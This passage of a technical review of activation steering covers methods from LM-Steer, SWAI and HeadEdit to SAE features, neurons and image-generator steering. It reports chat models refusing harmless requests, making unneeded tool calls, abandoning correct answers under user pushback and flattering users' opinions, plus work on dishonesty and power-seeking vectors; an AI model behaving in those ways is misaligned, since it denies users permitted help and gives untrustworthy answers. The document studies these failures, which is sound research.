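These results are limited evidence about today's chat models. GPT-2 only continues text, and 20 tokens is about one sentence, whereas chat models write long answers to questions. A score for abusive wording doesn't measure whether those answers are true, or whether politely worded instructions are dangerous. One sentence is also too short to show whether a steered model would stay coherent over several pages. Chat models have also learned behaviors that GPT-2 lacks, such as refusing some requests, and steering might disrupt them.

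### When a fixed list of words is enough

The soft blacklist is a simplified version of LM-Steer. It learns one offset for each token and adds that offset to the token's logit in every context. On toxicity, it came close to LM-Steer, and it beat DExperts and LoRA on average maximum toxicity.

This makes sense given what $W$ had learned. Han and colleagues broke the matrix into components and listed the words each one affected most. Many were insults such as "stupid" and "idiot", which are rude in almost any sentence, so knowing the context adds little. The list for one component also included "disabled" and "Republicans", presumably because toxic comments mention them often. A model steered this way might therefore avoid neutral sentences about disabled people or Republicans.

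Context matters more for sentiment. Unsteered GPT-2 produced no positive continuations from negative openings. At 762M parameters, steering towards positive text raised the positive share to 41% with LM-Steer, 36% with DExperts and 26% with the soft blacklist. DExperts did better at steering positive openings towards negative text, with 36% of its continuations still positive, compared with 55% for LM-Steer and 74% for the soft blacklist.

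In the sentiment test, unsteered GPT-2 continued neutral openings positively 50% of the time, but after LoRA training on positive text it did so only 27% of the time. Something probably went wrong with that training, so LM-Steer's advantage over LoRA isn't good evidence that steering beats fine-tuning.

### Scaling, adding and moving steers

The text changes gradually with the steering strength $\varepsilon$, though the result is sometimes awkward. In one example, GPT-2 Large continued the word "What" with an insult at $\varepsilon$ = −0.005 and with a sentence about car engines at zero. At +0.003, it wrote "What's on your mind?" twice.

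An engineer can combine two steers by adding their matrices, each multiplied by its own $\varepsilon$. Han and colleagues combined steers for sentiment and toxicity this way and could adjust both, but the two weren't independent, since more negative text also tended to be more toxic, as one might expect from how people write.

Moving a steer to another model takes more work, because each model arranges its embeddings differently. Han and colleagues used about 4,000 words found in both vocabularies to fit a matrix $H$ that maps the new model's embeddings onto the old model's. The steer for the new model is then

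$$W_{\text{new}} = H^{\top} W H$$

The mapping is imprecise, and large values of $\varepsilon$ made the text unstable, so the experiments used a tenth of the usual value. A steer trained on GPT-2 Large reduced toxicity almost as well on the smallest GPT-2 as a steer trained for that model (toxicity scores of 0.307 and 0.296), but did much worse than the model's own steer on GPT-2 Medium (0.308 and 0.215).

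They also tried steering against a prompt. GPT-J's output was positive 94% of the time when it was told to write reviews that were favourable overall. A negative steer lowered this only to 83%, so at that strength it mostly failed to override the prompt.

### Counting words instead of training

*Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, from January 2026, gets its offsets by counting words. Its method, SWAI, starts with texts that people have labelled, such as news articles written at elementary, intermediate and advanced reading levels. For each token, it calculates how much more common the token is at one level than at the others. It then divides the result by its estimated error, so that rare words don't get high scores by chance. For example, "people" and "because" score highly for elementary text, and "which" and "while" score highly for advanced text.

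At each step of generation, the program takes the model's 100 most likely next tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. This multiplies the odds of each of those 50 against any other token by e^1.5, or about 4.5. Tokens outside the top 100 are never boosted, which protects fluency. The method needs access only to the logits, whereas LM-Steer also needs the embeddings or the final hidden state.

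The researchers used SWAI with Llama 3.1 8B to rewrite articles at a chosen reading level. GPT-4o assigned the intended level to 85% of SWAI's rewrites, compared with 39% for GeDi, 37% for prompting and 35% for DExperts. Three human annotators recognised the intended level less often, in 78% of elementary, 63% of intermediate and 73% of advanced texts. In a similar test of politeness, SWAI scored 77% and prompting 57%.

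The researchers also corrupted the table of word scores to check that it was responsible for the gains. Shuffling the scores among the tokens lowered accuracy on reading levels by 28 to 46 percentage points. When they aimed for elementary text but used the advanced table, accuracy fell from 92% to under 10%. The gains therefore depended on which words received the bonus.

The comparison with prompting is weaker because the Llama models in this test were not trained to follow instructions, and 37% is barely better than guessing among three levels. A chat model would probably do much better if prompted to use easier words.

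### HeadEdit: correcting chat models at the first token

HeadEdit, from October 2026, targets mistakes that chat models still make after training. The experiments, mainly on Qwen3-4B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, aimed to stop the models from refusing harmless requests, calling tools they didn't need, and abandoning correct answers when a user objected.

HeadEdit shrinks or flips certain directions in the final state. To find them, He and colleagues use pairs of replies to the same prompt, one good and one bad, and subtract the good reply's final state from the bad reply's. They then subtract the average difference from each result and keep up to eight directions along which the remainders vary most. This is almost the opposite of difference of means, which keeps only the average. They usually discard the average because it can reflect the format or tone of the replies, but on tool use with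 Llama they got better results by keeping it.

The edit applies only to the first token of the reply. Since no later layer uses the edited state, the edit can affect the rest of the reply only by changing which token comes first. In one example, unedited Qwen began its answer to a harmless question with "I'm unable" and refused, but with the edit it began with "When" and gave a useful answer.

Accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and task. Qwen answered 72% of harmless requests, up from 57%, and refused as many unsafe ones as before. Its accuracy on factual questions where the user pushed back rose from 38% to 47%. In the tool-use task, its rate of unnecessary calls fell from 98% to 53%, but it also made only 81% of the necessary calls, down from nearly all of them. Overall, it made the right decision about whether to call a tool 66% of the time, up from 57%. Editing random directions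 had almost no effect, even when it changed the logits by the same amount.

He and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the same pairs, using LoRA with a method that trains a model to prefer one reply to another. HeadEdit was more accurate in five of the nine combinations. Fine-tuning was more accurate in the other four, including all three tests of whether the model stuck to correct answers. On that task, Llama's accuracy was 61% with fine-tuning and 49% with HeadEdit. Applying HeadEdit to the fine-tuned models improved six of the nine results and worsened the other three.

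### Does a hidden-layer vector just promote a word?

A vector added in the middle of a model might work the same way as these output edits. If it points towards the output embedding of "wonderful", it can stay in the residual stream and raise that word's score at the end, even if the layers in between don't use it.

In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with tool calls, in which a model writes the name of a program to use. They listed 15 tools and made a difference-of-means vector for each ordered pair, using the hidden states at the last prompt token of two example requests per tool. They then added the vector once to a new request, at a strength of 0.7. Adding it at the last layer switched the call to the target tool in 56% to 78% of the 210 pairs, depending on which of eight models they used.

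They ran two more tests on three of the models. In one, they replaced the steering vector with an output direction of the same length, made from the output embedding of the first token in the target tool's name. In the other, they removed the part of the steering vector that lay along any of the 15 tools' output directions and scaled the rest up to the original vector's length. The table gives the number of switched calls out of 210.

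| Model and layer | Steering vector | Output direction alone | Steering vector without output directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 20 | 92 | 2 | 91 |
| Gemma 3 4B, last layer | 119 | 136 | 1 |
| Qwen 3 4B, layer 24 | 125 | 45 | 112 |
| Qwen 3 4B, last layer | 150 | 165 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | 53 | 6 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, last layer | 125 | 159 | 0 |

At the last layer, the steering vector works by promoting the first token of the tool's name. The part that does this is a small fraction of the vector, but without it the vector has almost no effect. In the middle layers, removing that part makes little difference, and the output direction alone does much worse than the steering vector, so the vector must be changing what the later layers compute. Wu and colleagues chose the middle layer where the gap was widest, which exaggerates the steering vector's advantage,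 but it still did better when they repeated the test with other requests.

If the only goal is to get a particular tool name, intervening at the output still works better. Steering at the last layer switched more calls than steering in the middle layers at this strength, and forcing the first token of the name switched even more.

But changing one token can't separate tools whose names start the same way. Four of the names began with "get", so no single edit at the last layer could turn a request for `get_weather` into a call to `get_news`. Steering once at a middle layer could do this in principle, because the model can use the changed activations when it generates later tokens. This almost never worked at a strength of 0.7. At a strength of 2, it worked in 24 of 36 trials on Gemma, but in only two on Llama and none on Qwen.

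## Experiments that add vectors to hidden layers

The tool-call vectors came from comparing activations on contrasting examples. The other three main ways to find a vector for the hidden layers are to search with gradients, to take a feature from a sparse autoencoder, and to take the output of a single neuron.

### Searching with gradients

Gradient descent usually adjusts a model's weights, but it can also adjust activations. The program works backwards from the output to calculate how a small change to each activation would affect the result, then shifts all the activations slightly in the direction that improves it.

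PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), which Dathathri and co-authors published in 2019, calculates new changes to a model's hidden states for every token. It pairs a version of GPT-2 with a small scorer, either a list of topic words or a one-layer classifier. After GPT-2 predicts the next token, the scorer rates the prediction. The program calculates how to change the hidden states that GPT-2 keeps in memory to raise the score, takes a few small steps in that direction, and predicts the token again. A penalty for straying too far from GPT-2's original predictions helps keep the text fluent. Human readers judged about half of PPLM's passages to be on the requested topic, compared with roughly a tenth of GPT-2's own. The method is slow, and its changes can't be reused because they are calculated for one token in one text.

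A fixed vector avoids this, since someone can search for it once and then reuse it. Subramani traces the idea to a 2019 experiment on LSTMs, an older kind of network that carries a running state from each token to the next. For each test sentence, the researchers searched for a vector such that adding it to the model's state at every step made the frozen model write that sentence. With their largest model, they recovered at least 99% of the tokens. They also recovered strings of up to 28 random tokens almost perfectly. A vector of a thousand numbers can evidently encode any short text, so finding a vector that produces a certain text doesn't by itself show that the model has a corresponding concept.

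Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, moved the experiment to the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. They began with a random vector $z$ and used gradient descent to find the one that made a sentence $x$ as probable as possible:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_z \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

The experiment used 256 sentences from films, books, news and Wikipedia. Adding the vector at every token of a middle layer gave near-perfect scores for overlap with the target sentence. Adding it only at the first token of layer 6 still scored 99.8 out of 100.

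Subramani and colleagues also repeated the search from eight random starting points for each of 64 sentences. For 63 of the sentences, all eight vectors reproduced the sentence. The eight vectors for each sentence lay close together, and their average worked nearly as well as any one of them.

This made it reasonable to try averaging vectors across different sentences, which produced the restaurant-review vector behind "the desserts were very tasty". The researchers found a vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, then subtracted one average from the other. The resulting vector changed the sentiment of new sentences about as well as several models designed for the task, and it stayed competitive with only 10 reviews of each kind. Methods borrowed from machine translation did significantly better, though on a different test set. The experiment still required a slow search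 for every example, which the methods that followed avoided by averaging the model's own activations.

### Contrasting examples

Turner and co-authors introduced the simplest method, activation addition, in 2023. It needs only one pair of prompts, with no training or labelled data. In their best-known example, they ran GPT-2 XL on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at an early layer. They multiplied the difference by 5 and added it to the activations of the first few tokens of a new prompt. The model then continued "I hate you because" with affectionate text. However, a single pair also captures every other difference between the two prompts, such as which phrases usually begin with each word.

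Averaging over many pairs cancels out such accidental differences, provided they don't all point in the same direction. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering to a neural network for particle physics, calls difference of means the most common way to build a steering vector in language models.

The recipe goes as follows, with the averaging steps as *Selective Steering* (2026) writes them:

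1. Write a positive set of prompts in which the behaviour is present and a negative set in which it is absent. Keep the two sets as similar as possible in every other respect, to avoid the problem White had with the smile vector.
2. Run the model on each prompt $p$ and record its activation $x^{(k)}(p)$ at layer $k$, usually either at the last token or as an average over several tokens.
3. Average the activations in each set:

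$$\mu_{\text{pos}}^{(k)} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{pos}}}\sum_{p \in \text{pos}} x^{(k)}(p), \qquad \mu_{\text{neg}}^{(k)} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{neg}}}\sum_{p \in \text{neg}} x^{(k)}(p)$$

4. Subtract the negative average from the positive one to get $d^{(k)}$. Many researchers then divide it by its own length, so that the steering strength means the same thing at every layer.
5. Try several layers and strengths on prompts outside both sets, and keep the combination that produces the behaviour without spoiling the text.
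6. Add the vector at the chosen layer and strength while the model writes.

Researchers have varied almost every step. Li and co-authors (2023), in a method called inference-time intervention, worked inside the attention parts. Each attention part consists of several heads, which compare tokens in different ways and contribute separately to the residual stream. LLaMA, the model they studied, has 1,024 heads in its 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers showed the model questions with true and false answers and trained a linear classifier on each head's output to tell the two apart. They then kept only the few dozen heads with the most accurate classifiers. At each token the model wrote, they shifted the output $x$ of those heads to

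$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the head's "truthful" direction, $\sigma$ is the usual spread of the head's output along it, and $\alpha$ is the strength.

They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The intervention raised the truthfulness score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. This is a large gain for changing so few attention heads, although a current chat model would easily beat Alpaca's starting score.

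The same year, Zou and co-authors introduced representation engineering, which covers both detecting and controlling concepts in a model's activations. To study honesty, they compared a chat model's activations on the same statements under instructions to be honest and to be dishonest. They used similar contrasts for emotions and power-seeking. They then took the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which the differences vary most, instead of averaging them.

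Rimsky and co-authors returned to averaging with contrastive activation addition, which they applied to Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used questions with two possible answers, A and B. One copy of each question ended with the letter of the answer that showed a behaviour, such as flattering the user's opinions, and the other copy with the other letter. They recorded the residual stream at that final letter, averaged the difference between the two copies over many questions, and added the result at every token after the user's message. In the smaller model, the vectors worked best at around layer 13 of 32. The vectors shifted the models' choices on new questions about seven behaviours, as well as GPT-4's ratings of their open-ended replies.

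### Why the average works, and when it doesn't

These methods can give quite different vectors from the same activations. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) sets three of them side by side: the average difference, the first principal component, and the weights of a trained classifier, which it treats as the vector in inference-time intervention. It proves that the average is the best choice for moving negative examples towards positive ones. A simple version of the argument starts with pairs of activations, $n_i$ without the behaviour and $p_i$ with it, and a single vector $v$ that has to serve for all of them. The average squared distance that remains after steering is

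$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert n_i + v - p_i \rVert^2$$

and this is smallest when $v$ is the average of $p_i - n_i$.

A principal component can miss this average completely when a version of the method subtracts the average first, as HeadEdit does. Suppose that two pairs have the differences (5, 1) and (5, −1), which average to (5, 0). Subtracting the average leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the principal component points along the second axis, at right angles to the change that both pairs share.

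A classifier has a different problem, because it is trained to find whatever separates the groups most reliably. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* compares difference of means with the Fisher criterion, a statistical rule that favours directions in which each group has little spread. Suppose the averages of two groups differ by (2, 2), but the variance within each group is four times as large along the second axis as along the first. The Fisher direction is then proportional to (2, 0.5), which gives less weight to the noisier axis. This helps tell the groups apart, but adding (2, 0.5) to an activation from the negative group covers only a quarter of the difference between the averages along the second axis. Li and co-authors had found something similar in 2023, when shifting the heads by a difference of means worked better than using the classifiers' weights.

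The average can also mislead, because large effects in opposite directions can cancel out. If a vector makes half of the replies much more cheerful than intended and the other half gloomier, its average effect can still look fine. The proof also assumes that the goal is to make activations resemble those of the positive examples, but meeting that goal doesn't guarantee that the model will produce the text an engineer wants.

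Closely matched pairs help with both problems. A summary from the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, describes an experiment by Francesca Lucchetti and Arjun Guha. They started with programs for which a model correctly predicted a variable's type, such as number or text. They then edited each program, without changing what it does, until the model got the type wrong. Steering restored the correct answer. Vectors made from Python programs also corrected mistakes in TypeScript, and vice versa, so they probably captured something about types and not just the look of one language.

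### Using features from a sparse autoencoder

All of these methods start with a behaviour and look for a vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives an engineer a large list of vectors first. It learns to rewrite each activation as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(h)$ measures how active the feature is on the current token. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a label, such as "apologies" or "Python errors".

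There are two ways to steer with a feature. The first treats $d_i$ as an ordinary steering vector and adds $\lambda d_i$ at every token. The second, clamping, sets the feature's activity to a chosen value $c$:

$$h' = h + \big(c - f_i(h)\big)\,d_i$$

Clamping a feature sets its activity to a fixed value, so the amount added depends on the feature's existing activity. If a feature has an activity of 3 on one token and 0 on the next, clamping it at 10 adds 7 on the first and 10 on the second. Adding a fixed 7 on both tokens would bring the activities to roughly 10 and 7.

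The difference between clamping a feature and adding a fixed vector matters most when removing a behaviour. Clamping a feature to zero affects only tokens where the feature was active, whereas subtracting a fixed vector also affects every other token, perhaps pushing it towards something opposite to the concept. When the goal is to strengthen a behaviour, clamping keeps the feature equally active throughout the reply. Anthropic used this method to make its Golden Gate Claude demonstration mention the bridge persistently.

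Anthropic also tested how strongly a model can be steered before its general abilities suffer. It steered with 29 features and measured accuracy on MMLU, a large set of exam questions in many subjects. Steering factors between −5 and 5 made no significant difference to accuracy, and this range was the same for all 29 features. If this holds elsewhere, engineers could set limits once instead of testing every feature. Anthropic described the wider study's findings as preliminary and mixed.

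*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that even simple baselines outperformed SAE steering. One reason is that a feature's label describes when the feature is active, which may not match what adding it does. For example, a feature that is active on words about the sea might mainly serve to recognise them, and adding it might not make the model write about ships. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features by their effect on the output and discarded those with little effect, which made SAE steering two to three times as good. This suggests that at least part of the earlier poor performance came from how people chose features.

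### Using single neurons

The matrix columns in any model's feed-forward layers, like those that GPT-6 Astra edited in Qwen, can be used as steering vectors. If neuron $j$ has activity $m_j$ and column $w_j$, it adds $m_j w_j$ to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a November study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector that the model switches on in certain contexts. To steer with it, an engineer adds $\lambda w_j$ in any context, at a chosen strength $\lambda$.

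Steering with a neuron's vector requires no contrasting examples or second network. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, so the main task is finding a suitable one. Shone and Dunlap used three kinds of evidence: the passages that activate a neuron most, automated descriptions of those passages, and a readout of what the neuron's vector contributes to the output. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search then selected the neurons. The chosen neurons steered the open-weight models about as well as trained methods did.

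Interpretability researchers had mostly given up on neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examines what neurons add as well as what activates them. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" in response to both a prompt about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel (John the Evangelist). The neuron's automated description doesn't mention John, so someone who searched the descriptions for that name wouldn't find it. The neuron promotes "John" when its activation is negative, so an engineer would need to add $-w_j$ to steer the model toward the name, because adding $w_j$ would push the model away from it.

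Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A neuron's vector may therefore be less sensitive to the choice of layer than a difference of means, which comes from the activations of one layer. However, a single neuron's vector can't steer behaviours that no single neuron promotes. Such cases seem common, since the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong.

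### Where to read the activations

The choice of example texts and token positions matters a great deal in contrast-based methods, though most early papers treated it as a detail. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method the same and changed only the activations used to compute the vector.

Researchers tried to steer three chat models toward 20 behaviours. Eleven were mentioning a particular thing, such as cats or coffee, and seven were adopting a manner, such as being angry or using lots of emoji. The other two were refusing requests and giving nonsensical answers. The steered models answered ordinary questions unrelated to the target behaviour. A separate model judged each reply, and the steering counted as successful only if the reply showed the behaviour and was still readable.

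The texts used to make the vectors came in three versions. For emoji, the first version contained a question and an instruction to use many emoji. The second added an answer full of emoji, and the third contained only that answer. For each version, the researchers recorded either the last token's state or the average over all tokens. The table gives the success rates, averaged over up to five ways of turning activations into a vector.

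| Text the model read | State recorded | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction and question | Last token | 34% | 51% | 59% | 48% |
| Instruction and question | Average | 16% | 40% | 44% | 33% |
| Instruction, question and answer | Last token | 6% | 21% | 47% | 25% |
| Instruction, question and answer | Average | 23% | 53% | 52% | 43% |
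| Answer alone | Last token | 8% | 24% | 33% | 22% |
| Answer alone | Average | 12% | 19% | 28% | 20% |

On average, the best emoji vectors came from the last token before the answer, where no emoji has appeared yet, and the worst came from answers full of emoji. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good vector captures what the model is about to do. Activations from the answer itself reflect that emoji have already appeared, which is much less useful for producing more of them.

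In a further experiment that supports this, the researchers wrote prompts that stop just before the behaviour. The prompt for the dog vector, for example, tells the model to write about dogs, gives three sample answers that mention a dog, and ends partway through a fourth: "I feel less stressed with my". The state at "my" produced the best vectors for all three models.

That state also contains much that is unrelated to dogs, including the chat format and the general task of finishing a sentence. Ye and colleagues remove this by subtracting the state produced by a matched prompt that contains only the unfinished ending. This "tail subtraction" worked better than both a plain average of the positive examples and the usual positive-minus-negative contrast.

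The exact percentages call for some caution. For every source, the researchers searched over many layers and strengths and reported the best score, so an engineer using a single setting should expect less. Refusal and nonsense also make up half of the overall score, although they are only two of the 20 targets. The ranking also differs between models, since Qwen did slightly better with averages that included the answer. An earlier study of persona traits (Chen et al., 2025) reached a different conclusion about which texts make the best source. Still, the general pattern held when a second model rescored the replies. The pattern also fits the tool-call vectors and the "refusal direction", which both came from the last token of the prompt.

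The wording of the examples seems to matter less for the average effect. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, made contrastive vectors with seven types of prompt. All seven worked on average and none was clearly best, even though the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions.

The examples can also be artificial. When GPT-6 Astra made its vector against looping in Qwen, it wrote short artificial texts instead of collecting Qwen's actual loops. Wang and colleagues compared the two and found the artificial texts substantially more effective, probably because real loops differ from real solutions in length, topic and much else, while Astra's pairs differed in little besides the repetition. Writing a few closely matched pairs may therefore produce a better vector than collecting many loosely matched ones.

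### Averages or gradient descent?

Even a vector computed from clean averages of activations may not affect later layers as intended, because subtracting one average from another doesn't test the vector's effect on the output. Gradient descent can optimize the vector for that effect directly. Some researchers have returned to this method with a more useful goal than reproducing a sentence. They collect many prompts paired with the desired kind of reply and search for one vector that makes all those replies more probable.

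According to Hewitt, such vectors steer better than averages do, damage the text less, and cause less crosstalk, where a push towards one behaviour also changes others. Hewitt bases this on three pieces of work. One is Hewitt's own study, *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators*, which compares ways of finding vectors on tasks such as writing with positive sentiment. Another, by Cao and co-authors (2024), trains a vector in both directions at once, so that adding it should make the preferred reply more probable than the alternative and subtracting it should do the opposite.

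The result is expected because gradient descent optimises what the tests measure. It doesn't contradict the theorem in favour of averages, which is about moving activations close to other activations. In Hewitt's own experiments, the search, unlike averaging, also includes a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much, much as PPLM does. This may account for some of the better text quality.

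Averages are easy to try because they take only a few minutes to compute and need no training. They also come from activations that the model produced, while gradient descent can arrive at any vector that meets the training objective, even a strange one, as Hewitt's four-task vector shows. Methods such as ReFT-r1 and flow-based steering use training to learn more than a single fixed vector.

### Why multiple-choice tests can flatter steering

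Comparisons between vectors depend on the quality of the test, and much of the early work relied on multiple-choice questions. These are easy to run because the researcher runs the model once and compares the scores of "A" and "B", without generating or judging any text. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a review on the Alignment Forum, reports that most methods did well on datasets made for that method, and that researchers often skipped common benchmarks and the datasets from earlier work.

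Comparing only the probabilities of two letters ignores everything else the model might write. Suppose a model gives "A" and "B" a probability of 1% each, and a steering vector raises "A" to 2% and lowers "B" to 0.5%. The share of "A" in their combined probability rises from 50% to 80%, which looks like strong steering. Yet 97.5% of the time the model would write something other than "A" or "B", perhaps gibberish. A free-form test would reveal this. For the same reason, multiple-choice exams such as MMLU can miss damage to a model's writing.

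The letters can also leak into the vector. In contrastive activation addition, each pair of prompts ends in different letters, so the difference between them contains the behaviour, $s$, and the difference between "A" and "B", $a$. If "A" is the answer that shows the behaviour in a fraction $q$ of the questions, the average is

$$v = s + (2q - 1)\,a$$

The letters cancel when $q$ is exactly one half, but when $q$ is 0.7, the vector contains 0.4 times the difference between them. If "A" is also the more common answer in the test, the vector will score well partly because it makes the model say "A", which would be useless for an essay. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that steering can depend on such irrelevant factors, including the position of the answer and the choice of token, and that a vector may sometimes work only because of them.

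Steering sometimes improves written answers more than multiple-choice scores. In the TruthfulQA experiment, Alpaca's score for written answers doubled, but its accuracy on the multiple-choice version rose by only a few percentage points. A vector can make a model more careful in what it writes without changing which of several fixed answers it ranks first. However, free-form tests depend on a judge, usually another language model, which can be wrong.

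A more basic problem is that choosing an answer about a behaviour is different from carrying it out. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, studied this with two questionnaires about risk and two tasks in which a model takes or avoids risks. They made vectors in nine ways for four open-weight models and applied each at the same strength in both settings. Largely separate directions controlled the questionnaire answers and the risk-taking in the tasks. A vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious may therefore leave its risk-taking unchanged.

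## Experiments on image, speech and robot models

Researchers added vectors to change images several years before they did the same with text. Side effects are easy to spot in images, since anyone can see whether adding a smile has changed the hair.

### Latent directions in GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns a latent code, a list of random numbers, into an image in one pass. It is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Changing the code uses the same arithmetic as steering, but isn't strictly steering because the code is the network's input.

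In *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019) looked for directions that imitate camera movements and colour changes. They generated an image from a code $z$ and applied an ordinary edit to it, such as enlarging the centre. They then used gradient descent to find a vector $w$ such that the image generated from $z + \alpha w$ came as close as possible to the edited one. They used one vector for each edit and applied it to many categories of object.

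When Jahanian and colleagues moved a daisy down in an image, the network filled in sky above it, and when they moved it up, the network filled in grass below. Images became less realistic beyond a zoom of about eight times. A vector for redness recoloured a jellyfish but left a goldfinch yellow, and another vector turned red sports cars blue but did not affect fire engines. They traced this to the training photographs, in which nearly all fire engines are red. Across categories, a vector could change the images further when the training photographs varied more, although the correlations were modest, from 0.28 for horizontal position to 0.59 for brightness.

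In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) did the same for age, gender, smiles, glasses and the angle of the head. They trained a linear classifier for each attribute and moved codes at right angles to its boundary. The classifiers were over 95% accurate on clear-cut faces, but only 75% to 90% accurate on a much larger random set. Some vectors also changed more than one attribute, as White's smile vector had with gender. For example, a vector for age can add glasses, because older people wear them more often. To separate two such vectors, they subtracted from one the part that lay along the other, which is the same operation that HeadEdit applies to a language model's final state.

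Moving a face's code too far produced a different person's face. One likely reason, discussed in *GAN "Steerability" without optimization* (2020), is that a straight path can lead to very improbable codes, which rarely or never appeared in training.

### The bottleneck of a diffusion model

Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs. During training, a program adds noise to pictures and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, removes some of it, and repeats. This often takes 20 to 50 steps, though some fast versions need only one to four. The early steps settle the overall content and the later ones add fine detail.

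An engineer steering an image diffusion model can choose which steps and which part of the picture to change, as well as which layer, so they have more choices than with a language model. Many older diffusion models use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the picture to a small grid of activations, called the bottleneck, and then expands it again. Newer ones are often transformers, with a residual stream for each patch of the image.

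Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) showed in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* that simply shifting a diffusion model's predicted noise has almost no effect. The model uses each prediction both to estimate the finished picture and to work out the direction back towards the noisy one, and the two changes cancel out. They therefore changed only the prediction used to estimate the finished picture, by adding a vector at the model's bottleneck. A small extra network supplied the vector. Training it took about 20 minutes and was guided by a model that scores how well an image matches words such as "smiling face".

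The same vector had the same effect on different faces. Scaling it up strengthened the change, reversing it had the opposite effect, and adding two vectors changed two attributes at once. Olah later used these two properties, addition and scaling, to define the linear representation hypothesis.

Kwon and colleagues also asked 80 people to compare the steered images with edits by DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole model for each change. People preferred the steered images 95% of the time for ordinary changes to faces, 77% for churches, and 63% for faces in styles absent from the training photographs, such as Pixar characters. Some of this preference may be due to the fresh noise that the method also adds near the end to improve image quality, rather than to steering.

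*Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) used the bottleneck to imitate artists and found that activations for different artists stayed in separate clusters at every noise level it examined.

### Activation Transport: a map instead of a shift

A steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, so it can push some of them outside the target range if two groups of examples differ in spread as well as in average. Suppose one of the numbers in an activation takes the values 0, 2 and 4 for ordinary captions, and 5, 6 and 7 for captions that ask for a watercolour. The averages differ by 4, so difference of means turns the ordinary values into 4, 6 and 8, and both 4 and 8 are outside the watercolour range.

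Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, fit a line instead. They sort both sets of values, pair them in order, and find the $\omega$ and $\beta$ that make $T(a) = \omega a + \beta$ match the pairs best. In the example, $\omega$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 5, which gives exactly 5, 6 and 7. The steered value is

$$a' = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,T(a)$$

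so a strength of 0 changes nothing and a strength of 1 moves the activation all the way. They fit a separate line for each number in the activation. They also work through the layers in order, rerunning the model each time so that later lines take account of earlier changes.

In language models, the line did little better than a plain shift. The share of toxic continuations from Gemma 2 2B fell from 4.17% to 0.56% with the line and 0.54% with the shift. The line's advantage was that its strength needed less tuning. When Rodríguez and colleagues made the model write about chosen concepts, the line worked best at a strength of about 1, as it had for toxicity, compared with about 2.5 for the shift and 5 for inference-time intervention.

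They then used the same method on two image generators, SDXL and FLUX.1 Schnell. They fitted the maps on 2,048 captions, with and without words for styles such as anime or watercolour, and tested them on 512 new captions. A classifier recognised the style in about 12% of SDXL images without steering and 95% with it, and the steered images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. Inference-time intervention could also add styles, but its best strength differed between the two generators, and it tended to exaggerate the style and distort the content.

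The maps came from prompts that named the style, so the generators could evidently draw it already. Steering also lets the user adjust the strength of the style. A prompt can ask for a sketch, but it gives little control over how sketchy the picture looks.

### Sparse autoencoder features in image generators

A feature from a sparse autoencoder can be added to just one part of an image. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on four blocks of SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator. In their main test, they generated two images from prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig and a bunny, and moved features from one image into the matching region of the other. They tested nine kinds of edit, from changing an object to changing the background, and measured how closely the result matched the new prompt and how much of the original image remained.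 Features allowed finer control than single neurons or whole activation vectors.

One block worked best for adding, removing and changing objects, and another for colour, background and style. The features also worked without further training in the standard SDXL model, which takes many more steps.

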